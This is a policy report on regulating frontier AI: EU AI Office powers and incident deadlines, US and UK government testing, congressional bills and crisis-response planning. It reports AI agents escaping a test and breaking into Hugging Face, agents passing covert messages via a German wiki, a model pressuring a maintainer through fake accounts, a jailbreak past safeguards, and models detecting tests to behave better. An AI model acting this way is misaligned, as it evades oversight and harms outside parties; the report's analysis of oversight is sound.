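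3. Test the model and estimate how likely and how severe each harm is.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error, and hold the model back or add safeguards if they are not.
5. Send the AI Office a report that justifies the decision, normally before release.
6. Track serious incidents, report them and correct the causes.

These steps resemble those in the companies' own frameworks, and each company still chooses its own thresholds. The main difference is that a regulator receives the evidence. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators unless the company can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

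Signing the Code is voluntary, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way, and the Commission has told them to expect more scrutiny, according to Euronews (2025). The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai were not on the list.

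The Code sets four deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Type of harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

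The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports go to regulators, not the public.

The five-day deadline might have made a difference in July. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's shared service was discovered on 5 July. If it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had to report it by 10 July, the day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that the takeover did not count, because the agents had attacked OpenAI's own service. The AI Office also had no power then to order OpenAI to stop its tests.

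### The powers and their use

| Power | What the Office can do | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Demand documents and answers | Requests to more than 30 companies, then more to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Evaluation | Test a model or appoint outside experts to do so, with access to the model and its code | None announced |
| Corrective measures | Require safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | None announced |
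| Fines | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

A company can also be fined for giving incomplete information or refusing to take corrective measures. These fines could outweigh the profit from breaking the rules, while California's probably can't. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If breaking a rule would save that company €50 million, complying would be cheaper if the chance of paying the maximum fine exceeded about 8%.

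OpenAI and Anthropic both had incidents to explain when the powers took effect. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that, according to Commission officials, both developers had briefed them before going public. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. The officials were better placed to know than Benifei, but they did not say how far in advance they were briefed.

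The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked companies how they secured their models, let outsiders test them and monitored them after release. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their incidents insufficient and sent both companies further requests. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

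In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially, it was still assessing the companies' replies. Four months is not unusually slow for a regulator building a case that may end up in court, but it is too slow to contain an incident in progress.

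### Incidents that nobody reported in time

Two smaller incidents exposed weaknesses in the reporting rules. In May, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, a site that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language, to reach the internet. The site's operator had to suspend new registrations for four days and remove more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

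OpenAI did report the other incident, in which its agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to one another. The Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The timing matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks before the company publicly confirmed the incident.

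The wiki incident caused no measurable harm, so it doesn't clearly fit any of the Code's four categories. But an unauthorised message board was also one of the first signs of trouble before the attack on Hugging Face. Adding such near misses to the Code would give the AI Office earlier warnings.

Outside researchers discovered the wiki posts, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught. Since the deadlines start only when a company learns of an incident, a company with poor monitoring can go months without having to report anything. The Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may help when employees know about an incident that their company has not reported but can't help when nobody at the company has noticed it.

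### Models that are still in testing

The Act exempts research, testing and development of models before they go on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and attacks real systems, as OpenAI's unreleased research model did.

The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the AI Act's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, counters that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market. He sees no consensus on how the Office's powers apply before then.

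The Commission's reading makes more sense as safety policy, because a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. Its legal position is weakest for research models that never go on sale and strongest for models that later do, since their developers can't assess the risks properly without looking at what happened in testing. OpenAI's case falls between the two, because its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the attack. If Sol was on sale in the EU at the time, the attack was evidence about the risks of a product on the market, even on a narrow reading of the law. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the attack but that developers may not have to report similar incidents in future.

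Even if the Commission wins this argument, its strongest sanction is poorly suited to such cases. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But OpenAI would lose nothing if the Commission withdrew a model the company was not selling. Developers can also claim to have shut down a model and moved on to another, Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares. He suggests that regulators spell out which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a developer has fixed the problem.

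### Developers outside the EU

The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Office sent its first information requests to companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Large developers would be reluctant to give up European customers, so the Office has influence over work done in California.

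That influence has limits. Some companies may keep their most capable models out of the EU if the rules become costly enough, and an attacker elsewhere could still use those models against a European hospital. The Office also can't undo the release of an open-weight model, although it could fine the developer for releasing it without adequate safeguards.

### The industry's objections

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the main parts of the Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules would make Europe less competitive. Regnier replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. The EU later delayed the rules on high-risk uses but kept to its timetable for frontier models.

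Meta refused to sign the Code because it thought the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Code does go beyond the Act's wording. For example, it counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, while the Act's definition does not list them. But this is one of the Code's most useful additions, since a breach may be the only warning before someone gets hurt. Meta is also still bound by the Act, so refusing to sign leaves it less certain about what will satisfy the Commission.

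OpenAI signed the Code but wants the rules to stay flexible, proportionate and based on risk. The Code already allows for this by letting companies set their own thresholds. But in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, three civil society groups object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They say the EU needs to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

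### Mistral as a test of the rules

Mistral is based in Paris, under EU jurisdiction, and signed the Code in 2025. Yet it came last in the Summer 2026 safety index, which closed ten months after the duties began and two months before the Commission could enforce them. The result suggests that signing the Code did little to change what Mistral disclosed publicly before it could be fined.

The index is weaker evidence of what Mistral did in private. The Code requires companies to give their frameworks to the AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where this helps assess or reduce the risks. The index's reviewers could therefore have missed documents that the Office has. Mistral's strictest duties also depend on whether it has put a model above the threshold on the market since August 2025.

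The other companies' grades don't show much benefit from signing either. xAI signed the safety chapter and fell in the ranking, while Meta refused and rose. The next edition of the index will be a fairer test, because it can cover a period in which companies risked fines. If Mistral still has no full framework by then, the Office will have to decide whether to act against one of Europe's few frontier developers, and if it is lenient, fining American companies would look like protectionism.

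### Whether the Office has enough expertise

In June the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). According to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the Office, and Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford is its lead scientific adviser.

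METR's 11-week study of research at Anthropic needed about two and a half full-time staff. The Office would need 22 or 23 people, over 60% of a 36-person unit, to repeat it at all nine companies in the safety index over the same period. The Office could not also investigate two major incidents and read replies from more than 30 companies without doing some of the work less thoroughly.

The Office can hire outside experts, and in 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety. But METR, which already advises the Office, also works inside both companies under scrutiny, so relying on it more would add capacity but little independence.

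Legal power is still useful before the AI Office has the expertise to match it. In the spring of 2026, EU bodies could get access to Claude Mythos Preview only if Anthropic chose to give it. According to IAPP, Regnier warned that the Commission would secure access, if needed, once its powers took effect in August. By June, Anthropic had offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The warning may have influenced that offer, though Anthropic also had commercial reasons to cooperate.

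The Office can also demand evidence that a company has kept out of an outside assessor's public report, such as the material Anthropic removed from METR's. No company could give a regulator that right over its rivals, so the Act closes part of a system shortfall. The Office still needs the ability to judge whether the evidence supports the company's claims. Benifei told Soares that the Office has the powers it needs but not enough political backing, resources or technical expertise. The Commission and the EU's member governments would have to provide those, and neither better reporting by OpenAI nor a full framework from Mistral would replace them.

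## Government testing of models in the United States and Britain

The American and British governments have set up specialist bodies, CAISI and UK AISI, to test frontier models, but neither body has the power to demand access to a model or hold back its release. The EU's AI Office has roughly the opposite problem, with strong legal powers but too few people to use them.

### What a government tester can add

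Governments have information that private assessors lack. To check whether a model gives correct advice on building a nuclear or biological weapon, a tester has to know the correct answers, many of which governments keep secret. Intelligence agencies also know what hostile states' hackers can already do, which helps in judging how much a model would add. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a Senate aide who suggests that tests for weapons design might need national security expertise, while private testers might be able to check whether agents deceive their operators or escape.

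A government also has no model to sell, but it isn't entirely disinterested, because it buys AI. In June 2026 President Trump directed US national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An agency that wants a model for its own hackers may be less eager to keep it off the market.

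The largest potential advantage of government testing is legal authority. METR can examine Anthropic only while Anthropic agrees, but a legislature could give a public tester the right to examine any model and delay its release.

### CAISI and UK AISI compared

CAISI and UK AISI both began as "AI Safety Institutes" and later changed their names. CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency that will also verify DNA screening services. UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

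| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | National security risks, mainly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons; contact point for industry | Research on serious risks, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control |
| Budget | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | About £66 million a year in 2025 |
| Staff | A House bill would cap its specialist hires | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
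| Access before release | Voluntary agreements with developers; more than 40 evaluations | Voluntary; tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch |
| Published results | Some, such as its test of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 | Evaluations of named models, such as Claude Mythos Preview |
| Power to stop a release | None of its own | None of its own |

CAISI has gained access to more models through agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that companies including Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI review new models before release. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that some of CAISI's evaluations covered unreleased models. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the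 2024 agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests, so the public may learn that CAISI tested a model but not what it found.

At recent exchange rates, UK AISI's budget in 2025 was more than eight times CAISI's in 2026, although most of the leading developers are American. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law and authorise $20 million a year for it. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed amendments to authorise $100 million and remove the cap on technical experts, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money.

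### Executive Order 14409

US policy on testing rests mainly on an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. He had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it might make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The final text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets out a procedure for what it calls covered frontier models:

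1. Agencies develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models cross the threshold.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
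4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that defenders of critical infrastructure get the model early.

Participation is voluntary for developers. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models, although some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. (The FDA, the US Food and Drug Administration, must approve medicines before companies can sell them.) The 30 days are a maximum and the order sets no minimum, so a two-day review would satisfy it.

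The procedure covers only cyber ability, so a model could be very dangerous in biology and never count as a covered frontier model. CAISI's separate agreements do deal with biological and chemical weapons, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected the new process to draw on CAISI's expertise.

The order also addresses the backlog of software repairs by directing the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that checks reported flaws, decides which are most urgent and coordinates the distribution of patches. Maintainers lacked this kind of shared capacity during Project Glasswing. However, the Congressional Research Service points out that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury did not specifically request 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

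The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but decided not to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). There are good reasons to hide the test questions, since a developer could train a model on them and an attacker could learn from them. Those reasons don't apply to the timetable, the choice of trusted partners or what happens after a bad result.

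The summer's events exposed a larger weakness in reviewing models before release. The government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 went on sale on 9 July. Two days later, OpenAI's agents, some of them running on GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into Hugging Face. A pre-release review would not have covered the research model behind most of the attack, or shown how OpenAI's staff supervised their own experiments.

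### The export-licence letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The restriction applied inside the United States as well as abroad, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

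The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) appeared, but there is no serious doubt that it exists. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) is based on a copy of it. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later defended the letter before a House committee, according to S&P Global (2026).

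Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. A jailbreak triggered the directive. According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as narrow and says that, in the demonstration the company reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter. But a senior official told Fox Business that the company had been reckless and unwilling to address the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

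Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because the government did not publish its evidence. Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and that CAISI does such assessments, but other departments had not formally reviewed the letter. US officials and UK AISI had both tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release. If so, the government blocked the model within days of approving it. New evidence can justify such a reversal, but without a published standard nobody could tell how serious a jailbreak had to be for the government to block a model.

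The legal basis was equally uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Neither clearly fits, because customers use Fable 5 over the internet and never receive a copy, and the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such remote access was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

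Export law is also a clumsy tool for safety. The letter allowed any American, including a criminal, to keep using the model. Americans lost access only because Anthropic had no fast way to check users' nationality.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and soon afterwards he lifted the remaining restrictions. S&P Global calls this a partial reversal, but Lutnick announced that the controls "are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

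The episode made participation in the voluntary framework look less optional. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

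### Who could delay or shut down a model under the bills in Congress

Congress has several proposals for such a process but has passed none of them. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

| Proposal | Who faces tests or audits | Who could delay a release | Who could order a shutdown |
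|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July) | Frontier developers, with duties that depend on their size; independent auditors | No such power among the main duties its sponsors list | No such power among the main duties its sponsors list |
| Emergency shutdown bill (July) | No tests; covered companies must have a working "kill switch" | Nobody, except through an emergency order | Department of Homeland Security |
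| Cantwell's framework (October) | Frontier models, tested continuously by the government and private testers | Undecided | Undecided |
| House Democrats' plans (November) | Leading models, evaluated by independent experts | Not yet specified | Not yet specified |

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Obernolte introduced, resembles the state laws in California and New York. It relies on audits, incident reports and published risk plans, and would replace differing state rules with national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

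Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the emergency shutdown bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. A company could pay up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order.

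The power to order a shutdown would have done little in July, because nobody knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face until 20 July, and OpenAI then shut the models down on its own. The duty to have a working kill switch might have been more useful, because OpenAI overlooked a leftover version of the research model until 29 July. If a model earned more than $20 million a day, or about $7.3 billion a year, its earnings would exceed the fine for keeping it running, although few companies would openly defy an emergency order.

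Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants NIST to write safety standards for frontier models, including open-weight ones. Testing would continue after release, when users find new jailbreaks and developers add new tools. But her framework contains only principles, not legislative text, and an aide told Roll Call that negotiations would determine the penalties. Unless the government had the power to act on bad results, developers could ignore the warnings from continuous testing, as OpenAI's staff ignored theirs in June.

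Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, plans one bill requiring independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards and another clarifying when companies are liable for harm. Her party takes control of Congress in January. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that any such law is still unlikely to pass, because Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats could attach AI rules to a must-pass spending or defence bill. They also don't need the president's consent to call executives to testify, and the testimony might reveal some of the evidence that companies and agencies have kept private.

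### Microsoft's proposal

On 8 December Microsoft joined those calling for compulsory tests. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that the government test the most advanced models before release and set the standards they must meet. Less advanced models would face lighter scrutiny from their developers and private assessors.

Microsoft wants the law to create escalating powers in advance. A government worried about a model could first demand more information or tests, then require safeguards or set conditions on its use, and in the most serious cases restrict the developer's access to computing power. Mandatory testing before release implies a power to delay a release, though the executive summary does not spell one out. So does a speech the same day by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who wanted Congress to let an agency impose safety standards on AI much as the FDA vets medicines,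 according to Reuters' *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026).

The proposal also covers cloud providers, which the specialists in the MIT survey considered among the least responsible for AI risks. Providers would have to find out who is renting enough computing power to build a frontier model, who ultimately controls the account, and whether later activity suggests serious misuse. Banks already check their customers in a similar way. The cloud checks could cover some users of open-weight models, since many people who download a very large model need to rent the hardware to run it. They would miss anyone who owns enough chips. They would also miss anyone who uses a provider in a country without the rule, so Microsoft wants governments to agree on a common minimum.

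Microsoft has business reasons both to support and to oppose these measures. The compulsory tests would fall mostly on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest public models, but the customer checks would add costs to Microsoft's own cloud business. Microsoft also wants governments to build on practices "already emerging across industry", which would save time but give the companies being tested a large say in the standards. It says governments should still keep the final authority over requirements and important decisions.

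### The incident in UK AISI's own testing

Compulsory testing would mean more government laboratories running dangerous models with their safeguards off, which has already gone wrong at UK AISI. In a cybersecurity test in July 2026, UK AISI switched off Claude Mythos 5's cyber safeguards and left its internet access on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI found that no harm resulted and published its analysis in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

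The failure resembled OpenAI's poor containment in the same month, but it involved far fewer agents and had much smaller consequences. UK AISI could have closed most of this gap by itself, either by using a simulated software project or by requiring a person to approve any contact with a real one.

In follow-up work, researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so a tester who had only asked about its values would have missed the problem.

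A law that requires testing should therefore also require testers to keep models off the internet by default, warn affected outsiders quickly and report their own incidents to an outside body. California's law and the EU's rules place reporting duties on developers, so neither would clearly cover a public laboratory that let a model escape.

### Objections to mandatory testing

Investors worry most about delay. Technology shares fell sharply after the November elections, partly because of fears that the new Congress would slow AI development. If a model's release were delayed by a month, its developer would lose sales, and defenders would go without the better model for that month unless they got early access.

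The delay can be short if the government tests alongside the company. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model, so a 30-day government review that started on the day of the warning would have added three days. A fixed wait would also delay every release equally, without slowing the pace from one model to the next. A full month's wait would therefore shorten the four to seven months that defenders have before open-weight models catch up, but only once.

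Queues are a more serious danger. Suppose that nine developers each release four covered models a year, and that one government team needs 30 days to test each model. Each team could test about 12 models a year, so the government would need three teams to test all 36. With only two, about 12 models a year would not be tested on time. The law would then have to either let those models go on sale untested, which would reward developers for overloading the testers, or make them wait, which would punish developers for the government's failure to hire. Charging developers a fee to pay for enough testers would be better than either.

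Another objection is that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The secret framework has made this more plausible. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials share the classified threshold only "as appropriate". A company that knows the threshold can plan its releases around it, while a smaller rival has to guess. Publishing the rules and exempting small developers of less capable models would deal with most of this problem, and both would be easier under a law than through private briefings.

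Officials might also use the power for political ends. Before the June letter, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. No public evidence shows that the letter was further punishment. But an agency that can block a model without publishing its reasons could punish a company this way, and outsiders would struggle to tell. The agency should have to give reasons and meet a deadline, and the company should be able to appeal to a court.

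The shortage of expertise is the strongest practical objection to compulsory testing. CAISI's budget for 2026 is at most about a seventh of what donors committed to METR in six months. Smith and Obernolte want the government to hire more specialists. Until it does, a compulsory test could become a formality, or CAISI could rely so heavily on private assessors that it couldn't check their work. Cantwell's division of labour is a sensible start, because the government could concentrate on the weapons tests that nobody else can do. A legal duty would also give Congress a stronger reason to pay for the staff, though Congress has often created duties without funding them.

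Models increasingly detect tests, and may behave better during them. In UK AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also identified the situation as a test more often, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and that a test catches 90% of such models and never fails a safe one. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models detect the test and behave well, the test catches only 45% of the dangerous models, and that chance rises to almost 6%. An official certificate might then give the public more confidence than the test justifies.

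This affects tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. A model can hide a skill, but it can't fake a working attack on a browser, so a positive result is still good evidence. Testers can also rely less on staged scenarios by studying records of how the company's own staff use the model, and a law could give them access to these. The weakness is a reason to improve testing and to treat a pass cautiously, but not to leave testing to the companies, because their own tests have it too.

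### The case for keeping testing voluntary

Voluntary testing has achieved a good deal. CAISI has evaluated more than 40 models without the power to make developers submit them. Developers may share more with a partner than with a regulator that could use the information against them. Agencies can also change an informal arrangement in weeks, while a statute might stay fixed for years. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, described an earlier congressional report on AI as "rendered obsolete" by technical progress. Kessler doubts that more regulation "equates to more national security".

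Trump prefers what he calls self-policing. On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which each company will strengthen its internal controls, hire an independent auditor and have a committee of its board review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. It relies on private auditors and gives government testers no new access. The text says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

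The flexibility argument is a good reason to keep technical details out of the statute. Congress could write the duty to submit a model, the deadline and the right of appeal into law, and let NIST update the tests. The trust argument has been weaker since June, because developers now know that CAISI's parent department may use a different law to restrict their models based on what it learns.

Voluntary testing also leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks, the Congressional Research Service warns. Companies can already submit their models, and those that refuse are responsible for that choice. But a company that submits its models may lose weeks of sales to a rival that doesn't, and only Congress can fund CAISI's staff and require rivals to take part. If it doesn't, the government's main way to stop a dangerous release will still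 be a private letter under an export law that may not apply.

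## Plans for responding when prevention fails

Even a government that could block dangerous releases would need a plan for attacks that use a model already on sale or an open-weight model that nobody can recall. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately preparing for a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected one within six to twelve months. But the companies' planning is mainly about politics, including how to educate members of Congress and shape the laws that might follow. OpenAI says its teams also work through a range of scenarios, none of which it treats as inevitable.

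Getting the water running again would depend on other organisations, most of which have no direct contact with an AI developer.

### A hypothetical attack on two countries

Suppose a criminal rents servers from an American cloud company and uses stolen accounts to run several hundred agents on an American developer's model. The agents find a flaw in software that water companies in Britain and the United States use to control their pumps. One morning at six, pumps in both countries start to shut down.

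| Time | Who has to act | What they have to do | What might delay them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | British water company | Notice the false commands, run the pumps by hand, and call the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which leads Britain's cyber defence | Staff think the equipment has failed |
| 7:00 | NCSC | Link reports from several companies, rate the severity, and warn other utilities and CISA, its American counterpart | Each company reports a local fault |
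| 8:00 | CISA | Warn American utilities and ask what they have seen | Small utilities have nobody on duty |
| 9:00 | Cloud company | Find the rented servers and disconnect them | Managers fear cutting off an innocent customer |
| 10:00 | AI developer | Search its logs, close the stolen accounts and share what the agents were doing | Nobody knows which developer to ask |
| 11:00 | Software maker | Write and release a patch | Engineers need details that the cloud company has |
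| Next days | Utilities, health services, ministers | Restore the pumps, deliver bottled water and keep the public informed | Rumours spread faster than official advice |

Responders can undermine one another even when each makes a good decision. If the developer closes the accounts first, the criminal can switch the agents to an open-weight model on the same servers and continue the attack. If the cloud company wipes the servers, the attack stops, but investigators lose the record of which other utilities the agents had entered.

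A chain like this is also fragile. If five independent handovers each have a 90% chance of succeeding, the whole chain works only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A shared channel that alerted everyone at seven o'clock would remove most of the handovers.

British officials can't order an American cloud company to disconnect a customer, so they would have to persuade it or ask American officials to step in. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends drafting international agreements before a crisis, because leaders will have no time to negotiate from scratch during one. It also recommends back-channels between governments. For an attack like this one, Britain and the United States could agree in advance that either country's cyber agency may send an urgent request directly to a cloud company in the other.

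Deadlines for telling governments would matter too. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have developers write a "national security case" for each frontier system before deployment. They would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in it to a government agency within 24 hours, so that the agency could coordinate emergency containment. Reporting within 24 hours would be too slow once the pumps had stopped, but it would help more if the developer had discovered the stolen accounts a few days earlier.

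### The Scenario Response Registry

Mengesha proposes a way to find such problems in advance. In a crisis, the people in the table might be discussing their plans with one another for the first time. A Scenario Response Registry would have them exchange those plans beforehand, in five steps:

1. **Shared scenarios.** A public authority runs the registry, and an independent technical panel with rotating members chooses the scenarios. Some cross the usual boundaries, such as a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biology laboratory.
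2. **If-then plans.** AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They use a standard format with a time stamp.
3. **Checks.** The registry's staff compare the plans, look for gaps and overlaps, and suggest improvements.
4. **Drills.** Participants practise the scenarios together. The panel updates the scenarios after drills and real incidents.
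5. **Incentives.** Better plans could earn lighter regulation, access to public computing or eligibility for government contracts. Companies could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

Industrial companies have long kept registers of known hazards. Mengesha's registry would add plans for failures that have not happened yet. A basic version would need only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans, and regular tabletop exercises.

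### A sample filing

The cloud company in the water attack might file a plan like this one, which is invented for illustration.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | AI agents on rented servers attack water or power systems in two countries |
| Trigger | NCSC or CISA identifies a server, and the company's logs show traffic from it to a utility |
| Action | Within 30 minutes, cut the server off from the internet but keep it running to preserve evidence |
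| Notice | Within an hour, tell both agencies and the developer of any AI model involved |
| Who decides | The security manager on duty, without approval from senior executives |
| Resources | Three engineers on call at all hours, and $1 million to compensate customers disconnected by mistake |
| Reconnection | Only after investigators in both countries have copied the evidence |

The registry's staff would then compare this filing with the others. If the developer planned to close suspicious accounts immediately, doing so would warn the criminal while the servers were still online. The two companies could instead agree to act in the same minute.

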